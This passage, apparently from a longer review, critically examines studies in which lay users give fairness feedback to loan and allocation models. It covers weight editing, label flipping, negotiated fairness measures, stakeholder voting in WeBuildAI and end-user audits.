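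*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) turned the idea into design principles. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2021) applied eight of those principles to loan decisions.

| Principle | What it asks of a loan tool |
|---|---|
| Be iterative | Reveal more detail as the user asks for it |
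| Be sound | Describe the model truthfully, not as something simpler |
| Be complete | Show every feature the model uses |
| Don't overwhelm | Keep all this within what a person can take in |
| Be actionable | Let the user correct the explanation itself, for instance by dragging a bar |
| Be reversible | Let the user undo a correction |
| Honour feedback | Make the corrections count in the model |
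| Show incremental changes | Let the user see what each correction did |

Some of these principles conflict. A complete explanation of a model with dozens of features can easily overwhelm people. A program that applies all feedback will also apply bad feedback, and an undo button helps only if the user notices the harm.

Kulesza and colleagues tested the approach on 77 people with little or no programming experience, who had 30 minutes to teach a program to tell hockey messages from baseball messages. One group could only label messages, while the other could also see which words the program relied on and add, remove or adjust them. The second group labelled far fewer messages (47 on average, against 182) but produced better programs, with an average F-score of 0.85 against 0.77. They also scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked. However, both groups' programs used only a short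 list of words. When the researchers rebuilt them to use every word in the labelled messages, the programs from the group that had only labelled did better, at 0.94 against 0.87.

The experiment shows that ordinary users can steer a model, but not that they will make it fairer, because fairness, unlike message sorting, has no set of correct answers to check against. Even when correct answers exist, users may not improve a model. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer studied people who chose features for a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. On average, their changes did not improve the program and risked fitting it too closely to the examples at hand, which makes it worse on new ones.

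### Editing a weight or flipping a label

Suppose the lender's model has a nationality feature that equals 1 for foreign applicants and 0 for citizens, with a weight of −0.6. Tomas, a foreign applicant, scores −0.2. That gives him an approval probability of 45%, below the 50% cut-off, so the model refuses him. A user who thinks nationality counts for too much halves its weight to −0.3:

new score = −0.2 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.1

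new probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1)) = 52.5%

The model now approves Tomas. If the lender adopts the new weight for everyone, nothing changes for citizens, but every foreign applicant's score rises by 0.3, so the model also approves those whose probability was previously between 42.6% and 50%.

The user could instead mark the refusal as unfair. A program then adds Tomas's record to the training data with the label flipped from "refuse" to "approve" and trains the model again. The user doesn't need an opinion about weights, and the method works for models that have no single weight per feature. But the mark does not include the user's reason. Retraining may make nationality matter less, or it may make the model treat long repayment terms as a good sign because Tomas asked for one. One record among thousands also changes very little unless the program counts it many times.

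Flipping a label can also change what the model estimates. If the training data record who repaid, flipping Tomas's label marks him as someone who would repay, when the user may only have meant that his nationality should not count against him. After enough flips like this, the percentage on the screen no longer estimates the chance of repayment.

### A loan model with editable weights

Nakao and colleagues designed a counterpart to FairHIL for loan applicants. They held online workshops with 12 people who had applied for loans (three in the United States, five in the United Kingdom and four in Japan). Each national group met twice, for two hours each time. The researchers showed participants four invented applications, including two with very similar details and opposite results, and asked whether the decisions were fair.

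Participants wanted to know which features the model used, how much each one counted and how close the decision had been. They also wanted to compare similar applicants and change the weights. Some thought a person should settle doubtful cases, and one remarked that "AI is quite black and white".

The resulting prototype listed applications with the model's decision and confidence. Clicking one opened a bar chart of the weights of all 26 features, and users could drag the bars or mark the decision as fair or unfair. The prototype saved these edits but did not retrain the model, so users could not see the effects of their changes. It therefore did not follow the last two principles, and Nakao and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected people's feedback.

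They trained a logistic regression model on 70% of 1,000 real loan decisions from a financial company. The model performed poorly, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected applications) of 0.618, where guessing would score 0.5. Its disparate impact ratio for foreign applicants relative to citizens was 0.718, down from 0.854 in the company's own decisions, so training had made the inequality worse.

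In the online study, 388 people looked at the model's decisions on the other 300 applications for 20 minutes. The researchers asked them to consider whether the system was fair and to suggest improvements, but did not tell them to look for any particular bias. 230 participants edited weights, for an average of 3.7 applications each. When Nakao and colleagues pooled all the edits, the disparate impact ratio rose from 0.718 to 0.814, just above the conventional threshold.

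### How the researchers pooled the edits

For each application, Nakao and colleagues averaged the weights that users had suggested and used the averages to recalculate the result. If three users changed the nationality weight on Tomas's application to −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the recalculation would use their average, −0.2, and give him a probability of 55%. Applications that nobody had edited kept the original weights.

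The edits create a list of exceptions and leave the model itself unchanged. Another foreign applicant with the same details as Tomas would still get a weight of −0.6 and be refused if no user had opened his file. A new applicant would not be on the list, so the model would treat her as it did before. The rise to 0.814 is therefore no evidence of a gain for future applicants. To find out whether the gain carries over, the researchers would have to combine the edits into a single set of weights and test it on people whose applications nobody had edited.

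They came closer to this when they looked at users individually. They averaged each person's edits across applications into one set of weights and calculated the ratio those weights would produce. Of the 230 people, half raised the ratio, to an average of 0.91, and the other half lowered it, to an average of 0.63.

If people were not trying to change the nationality gap, we would expect a roughly even split. The average gain was larger than the average loss, which is encouraging, but random changes to the weights might have produced the same pattern, and the study did not include them as a comparison. The people who raised the ratio did not treat nationality significantly differently from those who lowered it (p = 0.27). They differed on other features, such as giving credit risk a less negative weight (−0.81 on average, against −1.00). The gain for foreign applicants therefore looks more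 like a side effect of those differences than a deliberate correction.

The ratio can also rise without the gap narrowing. If a model approves 50% of citizens and 36% of foreign applicants, the ratio is 0.72. If edits make the model more lenient, so that it approves 70% and 56%, the ratio rises to 0.80 but the gap is still 14 points. Nakao and colleagues do not report approval rates or accuracy after the edits, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise came from leniency.

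### Did users find the bias?

Nakao and colleagues conclude that participants seemed to identify the problem with nationality, because an average of 24% of the ratings on each foreign applicant's application were "unfair", compared with 16% for citizens (p < 0.001).

The distribution of the 2,637 "unfair" marks makes this hard to believe.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 57.6% | 20.1% |
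| Foreign applicants | 7.9% | 14.4% |

Only about one mark in seven fell on a rejected foreign applicant, although someone who had noticed that the model discriminates against foreigners would probably object mainly to those rejections. More than half fell on citizens whom the model had accepted. Accepted citizens may have been the largest group on the list, which would partly explain this. Some participants may also have meant that the model favoured citizens who did not deserve a loan. But the most common criterion that participants described afterwards was affordability, which 26% mentioned, compared with 16% for equality of opportunity. Many also said they had found no systematic errors.

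The model rejected foreign applicants more often, which could by itself explain the difference between 24% and 16%. If people object to rejections more readily than to approvals, foreign applicants will receive a higher share of "unfair" ratings even from users who never look at nationality. Comparing rejected foreigners with rejected citizens in similar financial positions would show whether nationality itself affected the ratings.

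Retraining the model on these marks would also have been risky. About 65% of them were on accepted applications, so flipping the labels would mostly have taught the model to refuse more people.

### Weak evidence about culture

In the same study, Nakao and colleagues examined whether culture affects fairness judgements. They used Geert Hofstede's framework, which scores countries on six dimensions, including uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguity) and indulgence (acceptance of enjoying life freely). They sorted participants into high and low groups on each dimension by their country's score. People from countries with high uncertainty avoidance marked 7.4 applications as unfair on average, compared with 4.5 for the low group. People from less indulgent countries marked 7.4 on average, compared with 5.5 for those from more indulgent countries.

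The number of tests alone does not explain these results. About one of the 18 comparisons in the main table should fall below p = 0.05 by chance, and five did. Two of these, the differences just described, would remain significant even after a strict correction for 18 tests. But the researchers also tested how often each group clicked on various features, which created many more opportunities for chance findings. Another test compared all 12 groups as if they contained different people, although each participant belonged to six of them.

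The bigger problem is that the differences may have nothing to do with culture. Of the 388 participants, 345 were from Europe. Everyone from the same country got the same scores, and Hofstede warned against using his survey to score individuals. The dimensions also overlap. Portugal scores 104 on uncertainty avoidance and 33 on indulgence, while Sweden scores 29 and 78, so the two strongest findings may both come from differences between the same few countries. Participants from those countries might also have differed in age or programming experience.

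Nakao and colleagues also compare the disparate impact ratios that each group's pooled edits produced. All 12 groups raised the ratio, but the researchers say three did not make the model fair enough. One of those three reached 0.799, 0.001 below the threshold. Since these figures also depend on the list of exceptions, they do not justify adjusting a loan model to its users' culture. A safer conclusion is that a bank should not assume ratings from one country will match those from another.

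### Retraining on decisions that people marked unfair

Taka and colleagues fixed several of these weaknesses. They used public data on whether borrowers had difficulty repaying, and tested the retrained models on 30,000 people whose applications no participant had seen. They also calculated accuracy, and seven fairness measures instead of one.

The researchers trained an XGBoost model, which combines the results of many small decision trees, on 70,000 records with 49 features. In the first study, all 58 participants marked decisions from a list of 1,000 other applications as fair or unfair, and 49 also changed weights. The participants did not see any effect of their feedback. Afterwards, the researchers retrained the model in three ways: with all the marks, with only the "unfair" ones, and with the marks and weights together. They adjusted how much each record counted so that the original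 data would not outweigh the feedback.

The table shows the model's results before and after retraining on everyone's "unfair" marks, which produced the largest gains on several measures. The average odds gap is the average of the between-group differences in approval rates among repayers and among non-repayers. The predictive parity gap is the difference that the outcome test measures.

| Measure (best value) | Gender | Marital status | Age |
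|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio (1) | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.65 → 0.68 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
| Equal opportunity gap (0) | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.38 |
| Average odds gap (0) | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.43 → 0.43 |
| Predictive parity gap (0) | 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.07 → 0.08 |

A fifth group measure, conditional demographic disparity, stayed at −0.04 for gender and marital status and close to 0 for age. Values at or below 0 count as fair. Of the two individual measures, consistency stayed at about 0.67, while the Theil index, which measures how unevenly a model's benefits are distributed among individuals, worsened from 0.30 to 0.32.

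Most of the group measures improved slightly. Taka and colleagues report the changes as percentages, which makes them look larger. For example, they report an average improvement of 7% in the equal opportunity gap across the three retraining methods, but the gap shrank by a few hundredths at most. The disparate impact ratio for age was still far below 0.8. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.0% with one method, which means about 490 more wrong predictions among the 30,000 people in the test, and to 66.1% and 65.5% with the other two. Some of this loss is expected, because the test counts a prediction as correct if it matches what borrowers did, while the flipped labels train the model towards what raters thought was fair.

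The weight edits give a better idea of what people wanted. More participants edited car ownership than any other feature, and 39 of them cut its weight by an average of 63%. Another 28 cut the weight of gender, by 73%. Those who edited income and property ownership raised those weights roughly fourfold. Like the users of the earlier prototype, participants seem to have cared a lot about whether applicants could afford the loan. Such edits can widen the gap between groups if one group has less income and property, so the program can score worse on a group measure even when it reflects the changes people asked for.

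Taka and colleagues also trained a separate model for each participant. In about a quarter of these models, the disparate impact ratio for gender got worse. Participants' age, gender and ethnicity did not predict whose feedback helped. The results fluctuated as the program added marks one at a time, so the researchers averaged the scores of all the versions up to the last one. This makes the trend easier to see, but the averages don't describe any single model that a bank could use.

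### Does it help to see the effect?

Taka and colleagues suggest that participants in the first study were "flying blind". For the second study, they built a simpler screen and gave it to 66 people. Whenever a participant marked a decision as unfair or changed a weight, the program retrained that person's model and updated the accuracy shown, along with charts of the disparate impact ratio and average odds gap for gender, age and marital status. Participants could also undo their latest change. With these features, this version followed the principles about reversibility, honouring feedback and showing incremental changes.

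Afterwards, the researchers again pooled everyone's feedback into one model. For counterfactual fairness, the table shows the share of people whose decisions pass the usual test.

| Measure | Before | With "unfair" marks | With marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Consistency | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Disparate impact ratio: gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Disparate impact ratio: marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
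| Disparate impact ratio: age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Average odds gap: gender | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Average odds gap: marital status | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Average odds gap: age | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Counterfactual fairness: gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Counterfactual fairness: marital status | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Counterfactual fairness: age | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

These results are worse than those of the first study. Retraining on the marks alone improved the disparate impact ratio for marital status but lowered it for gender and age. Adding the weight edits lowered all three ratios, and the ratio for gender fell to 0.78, below the conventional threshold of 0.8. Taka and colleagues describe the changes for gender as slight and say that the ratio stayed above 0.8, but that is true only of the model without the weight edits.

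The pooled model may be an unfair test of the live display, because each participant saw only the effects on their own model. The individual models did somewhat better. For age, the average odds gap shrank by 5% to 7% on average, but the disparate impact ratio fell by 6% to 7%. For gender, all three measures got slightly worse on average. The age ratio fell even though it was the lowest ratio on the screen and participants could watch the figures change and undo their changes.

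Comparing the two studies cannot show whether seeing the effect helps, because too much else changed between them. The second used a much smaller training set, a different starting model, 100 applications instead of 1,000 and no "fair" marks. The gender ratio also had less room to improve, since it started at 0.85. A proper test would randomly assign people to use the same model with or without the live charts. There is no evidence yet that the charts made people's feedback fairer on the measures displayed.

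Participants may have wanted a different kind of fairness. Before they started, 31 of the 66 chose the statement that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them, which is closest to counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual fairness hardly changed, and the screen did not show it. Another 25 chose a statement about not disadvantaging protected groups. When asked how they had checked fairness, 36 said they had used the disparate impact ratio, and 35 said they had looked through applications and relied on intuition. The task was also mentally demanding, and 17 people complained of too much information or too little time. Taka and colleagues recommend allowing at least an hour instead of 20 minutes.

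A live display can also stop people from imagining progress. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had participants give feedback to systems whose accuracy never changed. Those who corrected the outlines of objects in photographs, a task with right answers, trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than those who only said whether the system was right. Everyone in that experiment thought the system was getting worse. But when participants chose the words that best revealed a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion, they thought the system was improving. Fairness feedback is closer to the second task, so users may well believe a loan model is getting fairer when it is not.

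### Removing a rule from a decision tree

A feature's weight applies throughout a model, but using that feature may be reasonable in one decision and unfair in another. *FairLoop* (Möhrlein, Käppel et al., 2025) illustrates this with simulated data on cancer screening. Gender is a reasonable basis for choosing between a prostate and a breast examination, but not for refusing women screening altogether. Lowering the weight of gender would reduce its influence on both decisions.

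FairLoop works on neural networks, whose weights are hard for people to interpret, so it first trains a decision tree, a branching set of yes/no rules, to imitate the network. The user can delete an unfair rule or have the program rebuild that branch without using gender. The program relabels the training data with the edited tree and continues training the network on the new labels. The user can then extract a new tree to check whether the rule is gone, and repeat the process.

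This feedback is more precise than flipping one person's label, because the user says which rule is wrong. But the tree only approximates the network, and FairLoop takes every new label from the tree, so the network can also learn the tree's mistakes in cases unrelated to the deleted rule. Larger trees approximate a network better but are harder to read.

FairLoop does not calculate fairness measures, so users have to inspect the next tree to judge whether they succeeded. Möhrlein and colleagues had not tested it with users, and their claim that people without programming experience can use it effectively is still unproven.

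Commercial software varies in how closely it connects feedback to the model. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), which covers tools that build models for HR departments, DataRobot lets users set protected features, measures and thresholds. Dataiku relies more on users to work out the effects of their changes from updated reports.

### Harmful feedback

Feedback can make a model less fair if the user giving it is careless, wants to do harm or has a different idea of fairness. Taka and colleagues warn that a "bad actor" could deliberately add unfairness to a model. They suggest ignoring people who consistently give bad feedback, or rejecting particular pieces of it, but note that what counts as bad depends on the measure.

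The obvious filter keeps only the feedback that improves a chosen measure. In the study by Nakao and colleagues, it would keep the 115 people who raised the disparate impact ratio and ignore the 115 who lowered it. The pooled result would score very well on that ratio, but the filter would exclude people for caring about affordability and keep others whose edits helped foreign applicants by accident. A bank that trusts one measure that much does not need ratings, because its programmers can adjust the model to that measure directly.

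Filtering feedback by how people gave it is easier to defend than filtering it by the direction in which it changed the model. Nakao and colleagues excluded 155 people, more than a quarter of participants, because they finished implausibly fast, did not use the prototype or left questionnaires incomplete. A tool could also show the same application twice, some time apart, and give less weight to people who contradict themselves. Neither check would stop someone who sabotages the model with careful, consistent feedback.

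Limiting each person's influence offers some protection against sabotage. Suppose five people edit the nationality weight on Tomas's application. Three choose −0.3, one chooses −0.2, and the fifth, who wants foreigners refused, chooses −1.0. The average is −0.42, which gives Tomas a probability of 49.5% and a refusal, although any of the other four edits alone would have got him the loan. If the median (the middle value) is used instead, the weight is −0.3 and he gets the loan. But using the median doesn't help if most of the raters are hostile, and it also ignores a lone user who has spotted something the others missed.

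Repeated ratings of the same application cause a similar problem. Taka and colleagues showed applications to everyone in the same order. As a result, many people rated the same ones, and the pooled training data contained several copies of those applications, sometimes with opposite labels. An organised group could exploit this by rating the same few applications again and again. Counting each application once, with a label that reflects all its ratings, would limit the damage, and showing applications in random order would spread the ratings more evenly.

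Whatever filter it uses, a bank should test the changed model on applicants nobody has rated before using it, and should compare accuracy and several fairness measures. In the second study by Taka and colleagues, adding people's weight edits worsened the disparate impact ratio for age from 0.63 to 0.53. If its own test showed a similar drop, the bank could keep the version without those edits. It should also check which decisions have changed and ask some of the raters whether they wanted those changes. If half of them wanted more foreign applicants approved and the other half wanted fewer people to get loans they can't afford, no filter can resolve the disagreement, and they will have to discuss it.

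## Combining the judgements of many people

Discussion takes time, so a bank whose raters disagree may prefer to average their ratings, much as researchers have pooled people's edits to a model's weights. An average can hide serious harm to a few people, even though it seems impartial because it counts everyone equally.

Suppose 100 people rate two loan models from 1 to 5. Model X refuses almost everyone from one postcode. The 20 raters who live there give it a 1, and the other 80 give it a 4. All 100 give model Y a 3.

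| Way of combining the ratings | Model X | Model Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.4 | 3.0 | X |
| Median | 4 | 3 | X |
| Average among the least satisfied group | 1 | 3 | Y |
| Average, if half the raters came from that postcode | 2.5 | 3.0 | Y |

To choose a row, someone has to decide how much a serious harm to a few people should count against a mild preference among many. The last row shows that whoever recruits the raters can change the winner without changing the formula.

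Voting on one criterion at a time can also fail, because the winning criteria may be impossible to meet together. Suppose Ana wants demographic parity and a model that predicts repayment, and accepts unequal error rates. Ben wants equalized odds and a model that predicts repayment, and accepts unequal approval rates. Cara wants demographic parity and equalized odds, and would hand out loans by lottery to get them. Each view is consistent, and demographic parity, equalized odds and predicting repayment each win by two votes to one. But if the groups repay at different rates, no model can meet all three criteria.

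### Negotiating over measures

EARN Fairness (explain, ask, review and negotiate) leaves people to resolve such conflicts among themselves. Luo and colleagues tried it with 18 people who had no background in AI, using the German credit records and a logistic regression model. Each person had a one-hour individual session, then a one-hour team session.

The accompanying tool, the Fairness Explainer and Explorer, lists each applicant's details, the credit rating experts gave and the rating the model predicted. It covers eight fairness measures: demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, the outcome test, consistency, counterfactual fairness, conditional statistical parity (equal approval rates among comparable people) and predictive equality (equal approval rates among people with bad credit).

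Users drag a slider to set the largest gap they would accept, and a dot for each measure turns green if the model passes and red if it fails. If a measure is unclear, they can open a view that sorts pictures of individual applicants into the boxes that the formula counts. They can also change an applicant's rating and see how the group measures change.

In the individual sessions, participants ranked their three favourite measures. Seven put conditional statistical parity first, six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency, with two people naming a tie. Equal opportunity and equalized odds got one first place each, and demographic parity got none. One manager wanted comparisons with other managers, because mixing different jobs seemed unfair in itself. Another participant objected that age affects people's employment and credit history, so comparing only people with similar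 histories could hide a bias against the young.

Participants also set the largest gap between groups that they would accept, which ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points. Only two of the 18 chose the same thresholds for groups, subgroups and individuals.

### What the teams agreed on and what they lost

Luo and colleagues formed three teams of six, though one person did not turn up. They put people with similar rankings in different teams, told the teams that every member had to approve the result, and then let them work on their own.

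| Team | What happened | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority votes cut the list to two measures, which then tied 3–3 | Conditional statistical parity for subgroups, then counterfactual fairness if someone complains |
| 2 | Everyone defended their own choices and nobody moved; a vote failed because the team accepted only unanimous decisions | Conditional statistical parity for subgroups, then counterfactual fairness and consistency |
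| 3 | Two people dominated a debate | Counterfactual fairness, then conditional statistical parity for subgroups |

All three teams reached an agreement without help, which is encouraging. But they did so by combining measures, as one would expect when every member has a veto and the team has an hour to finish. The teams did not have to agree on thresholds, so much of the disagreement remained. In Team 2, one member would have accepted a 30-point gap between groups, while another would have accepted no gap.

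The three compromise agreements also left out every measure that compares a model's errors across groups (equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive equality), although 16 of the 18 participants had included at least one in their individual rankings. Support was split among these three similar measures, mostly as second or third choices, so each seemed to have little support on its own.

Team 1's complaints procedure may offer little protection. One participant noticed that changing applicants' protected attributes made little difference to the model's predictions, because the weights on those attributes were close to zero. If the model refused someone because of a proxy for a protected attribute and they complained, the counterfactual test would not detect the problem.

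For teams that cannot agree at all, Luo and colleagues suggest giving each fairness measure 3, 2 or 1 points for each first, second or third place ranking. Conditional statistical parity would then win with 36 points, ahead of consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. However, they are wary of technical solutions to a partly social problem.

Other reasonable rules produce different winners from the same rankings. Nine people put an individual measure first, seven a subgroup measure and two a group measure, so a vote on the type of measure would favour individual fairness. Counterfactual fairness would then beat consistency by six first places to five, but consistency would win on points. Because the choice of rule can decide which measure wins, whoever chooses the rule should do so before seeing the rankings.

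### Models that vote on people's behalf

Negotiation is impractical when decisions come up every few minutes. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations that distribute it, and volunteers drive it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handles over 100 donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves driving, but donors are often in wealthier areas, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations.

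In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built a model of each stakeholder's preferences and had the models vote on every donation. Over a year they worked with a charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors, who together produced 23 models.

Participants first made 40 to 50 choices between two invented recipients, which differed on factors such as travel time, poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. A program then searched for the weights (β) that best reproduced each person's choices:

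score of a recipient = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + β₃ × weeks since last donation + …

Participants could also write their own scoring rule. The researchers showed them this rule and the learned model without saying which was which, pointed out the cases where the two disagreed, and asked which was closer to their beliefs. Of the 15 people who reached this step, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

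The method used to ask people for their views affected what they seemed to believe. One of the charity's staff thought about daily operations and favoured short journeys when she chose between recipients, but favoured poor areas when she wrote a rule. She decided that the model learned from her choices was closer to what mattered in practice. A tool that offered only one method would have recorded only one of her views.

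For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients. The Borda rule then turns the rankings into points. With m recipients, a model gives

points = m − position in its ranking

The recipient with the most points comes first. Suppose three models rank recipients A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins even though three of the five models rank A first. The rule favours options that most people find acceptable over those that a narrow majority loves. Removing a losing option can also change the winner. If C is closed that day, A beats B by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

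### Unequal votes and the results

All but one of the participants the researchers asked thought a group's influence should depend on its role. The researchers averaged the participants' suggestions and divided each group's share equally among its models.

| Group | Models | Votes for the group (of 100) | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
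| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

One member of staff therefore had as much influence as five people from recipient organisations. Participants justified this by saying that the staff ran the service and knew most about it. The staff also gave more weight to travel time than to most other factors, while the other groups spread their weights more evenly. The split of votes therefore made the algorithm favour shorter journeys more.

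*WeBuildAI* reports a simulation in which the algorithm reallocated 1,760 past donations. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one gets them all.

| Result | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
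| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on every measure, but the simulation doesn't show that participation was the reason. Lee and colleagues attribute part of the old inequality to memory, because dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had recently dealt with. Any program that considers every eligible organisation each time would avoid this, and choosing at random gave a Gini index of 32, even lower than the algorithm's. Comparing the algorithm with one built only from the staff's models would show what the other groups contributed. The simulation also included only some of the constraints dispatchers face.

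All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer, and some called the voting democratic, although three had trouble thinking of an alternative to compare it with. Staff learned that volunteers cared less about driving time than they had assumed.

One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after seeing that the staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, though she still called the algorithm fair. She also wondered whether others had put as much thought into their models as she had. She was glad that a dispatcher would make the final choice from a list of twelve recommendations that shows how each group ranked every option.

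### Adjusting the result together

People can also agree directly on a result rather than a rule. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, had 71 people in 23 groups divide goods with Spliddit, a website whose algorithms guarantee certain kinds of fair division. The interface explained those guarantees, showed how each person's stated preferences had led to the result, and let the group discuss and change it.

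Explaining the guarantees did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Showing how the result came about raised perceived fairness in some cases and lowered it in others. Letting groups change the result improved perceived fairness in all cases, partly because people discovered for themselves that no division was perfect.

This supports Yurrita and colleagues' finding that the chance to appeal affects how fair people think a procedure is. It is harder to apply to loans, however. Three people sharing goods can all see what each of them would lose in a swap, while refused applicants never meet and have nothing to trade.

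### Pooling what users notice

Some tools are meant to collect evidence of unfairness rather than to help people agree on a policy. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) point out in *End-User Audits* that experts only test the hypotheses they think of. Their tool, IndieLabel, helps people without technical training form a hypothesis about a system, gather evidence and write a report for its developers.

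A user of IndieLabel rates a small number of online comments for toxicity. The program compares her ratings with other people's and predicts how she would rate the rest of a large collection, assuming that she will keep agreeing with those she has agreed with so far. Online shops use the same technique, called collaborative filtering, to recommend products. IndieLabel then shows her where its predictions differ from the ratings of the system she is assessing.

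The method saves a lot of work, but some of the disagreements it finds will be prediction errors. Suppose a user would disagree with the system about 50 of 1,000 comments, and the program finds 45 of them. If it also mispredicts her view of 10% of the other 950, it will show her 95 false disagreements, more than twice the 45 real ones. So she needs to read the comments before she reports a pattern.

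Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes a test in which lay users audited Perspective API, a widely used program that scores the toxicity of text. They found the problems that experts already knew about, as well as other kinds of bias that nobody had flagged. Stanford researchers and a non-profit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, later released the auditing tool publicly, according to *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* by Lam, Pan and colleagues.

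WeAudit applies the same idea to programs that generate images. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes its two connected loops. In the first, users try different prompts and inspect the images. For example, someone might ask for pictures of a bank manager and notice that nearly all of them show men. In the second, users reflect on what they found, report it, discuss it with others and verify it. Users can see worked examples and what others have tried.

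In a field study lasting several weeks, WeAudit's users found subtle failures that others had overlooked. Industry practitioners considered the reports actionable and were interested in using them in their regular evaluations, which is encouraging but doesn't show that any model was corrected. Audits that users organised themselves provide firmer evidence of change. According to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), some of these led major technology companies to change or abandon algorithms. Companies have also invited scrutiny, as Twitter did in 2021 when it offered a bounty for finding biases in its image-cropping algorithm.

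### Public audits in 2026

Park and colleagues built on WeAudit to examine language models that advise people on what to buy. They had 71 people look for failures in a shopping assistant, with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested things to try, another flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report. With this help, the share of attempts that provoked a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of approaches.

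But the participants often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with few changes. If 71 people approve the same program's verdict, their combined approval provides much less evidence than 71 independent judgements. A tool could ask for a person's own verdict before showing the agent's. The four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what an audit had covered and whether they could reproduce each failure after a fix. They also thought someone should evaluate the auditing agents.

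*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system for communities to evaluate language models using their members' ordinary conversations. The system records what each person was trying to do and whether they thought the model helped, and it can compare the answers of different groups. This could show that a model gives one group worse financial advice than another.

In *Beyond Bias Detection* by Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), 110 lay people assessed descriptions of 13 government decision systems. Their judgements of risk broadly matched experts' ratings of severity, and they applied their values consistently while adjusting to each case. However, people who recognised a bias did not always make it a priority for the system's design. An organisation may therefore rank biases differently if it counts how many people noticed each one than if it asks people which to fix first.

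The introduction may have influenced these results. Participants first followed the reasoning of Eric, a fictional and compassionate social worker, and some may have adopted his concern for disadvantaged groups.

### Who is missing

The clients who eat the food had no vote in the food donation project. Lee and colleagues give several reasons: clients generally do not know how the donations reach them, the charity had no contact details for them, and staff at the recipient organisations could speak for them. The lack of contact details was a real obstacle, but the argument about knowledge is weaker, because clients can say whether food reaches their neighbourhood without understanding how it is dispatched.

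Other gaps came from relying on volunteers. All but one of the participants were white, and the charity's drivers needed a car and free time. Eight participants left before the end, and their models' votes still counted although these participants had never compared their models with an alternative. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more widely, include clients and provide some teaching beforehand.

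Better recruitment does not help if the organisation has already made the important decisions. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers and found that most projects consulted people about particular settings but did not let them make key design decisions. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences may even hold back social justice. A family can rank the available schools, but cannot use the ranking to say that every school should be good. Similarly, participants in EARN Fairness could choose how to measure a credit model's fairness, but not whether a bank should use such a model.

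### Confident mistakes

Combining many judgements can cancel out errors, but only if people make different ones. Suppose 25 people answer a yes/no question, such as whether a model approves fewer women. If each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. If a misleading chart lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 15% of the time, and adding more people will lower that figure further.

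Group discussion can spread a misunderstanding as well as correct it. In Team 3 of the EARN Fairness study, one of the two dominant speakers argued for putting counterfactual fairness first, saying "You eliminate the bias first and then you think about employment", and the team agreed. But a model can pass the tool's counterfactual test and still discriminate through employment.

*Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* (2024) cites research showing that the biases people recognise depend on their experiences, and that users who audit algorithms often rely on second-hand knowledge. These findings are a reason to recruit people with varied experience and to check their claims against data.

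Lee and colleagues suggest judging the quality of people's contributions by how long they spend and how accurately a model predicts their choices. These checks would catch careless participants, but someone who consistently applies a mistaken belief would pass both. Comprehension checks are more likely to reveal the mistake.

Participants might also vote strategically. Lee and colleagues think this is almost impossible because each model affects many unpredictable decisions, but that seems too optimistic. A large food pantry could favour large organisations in every comparison and benefit whenever it was eligible. Its limited share of the votes is a better safeguard than the unpredictability of the decisions.

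### Majorities and the people affected

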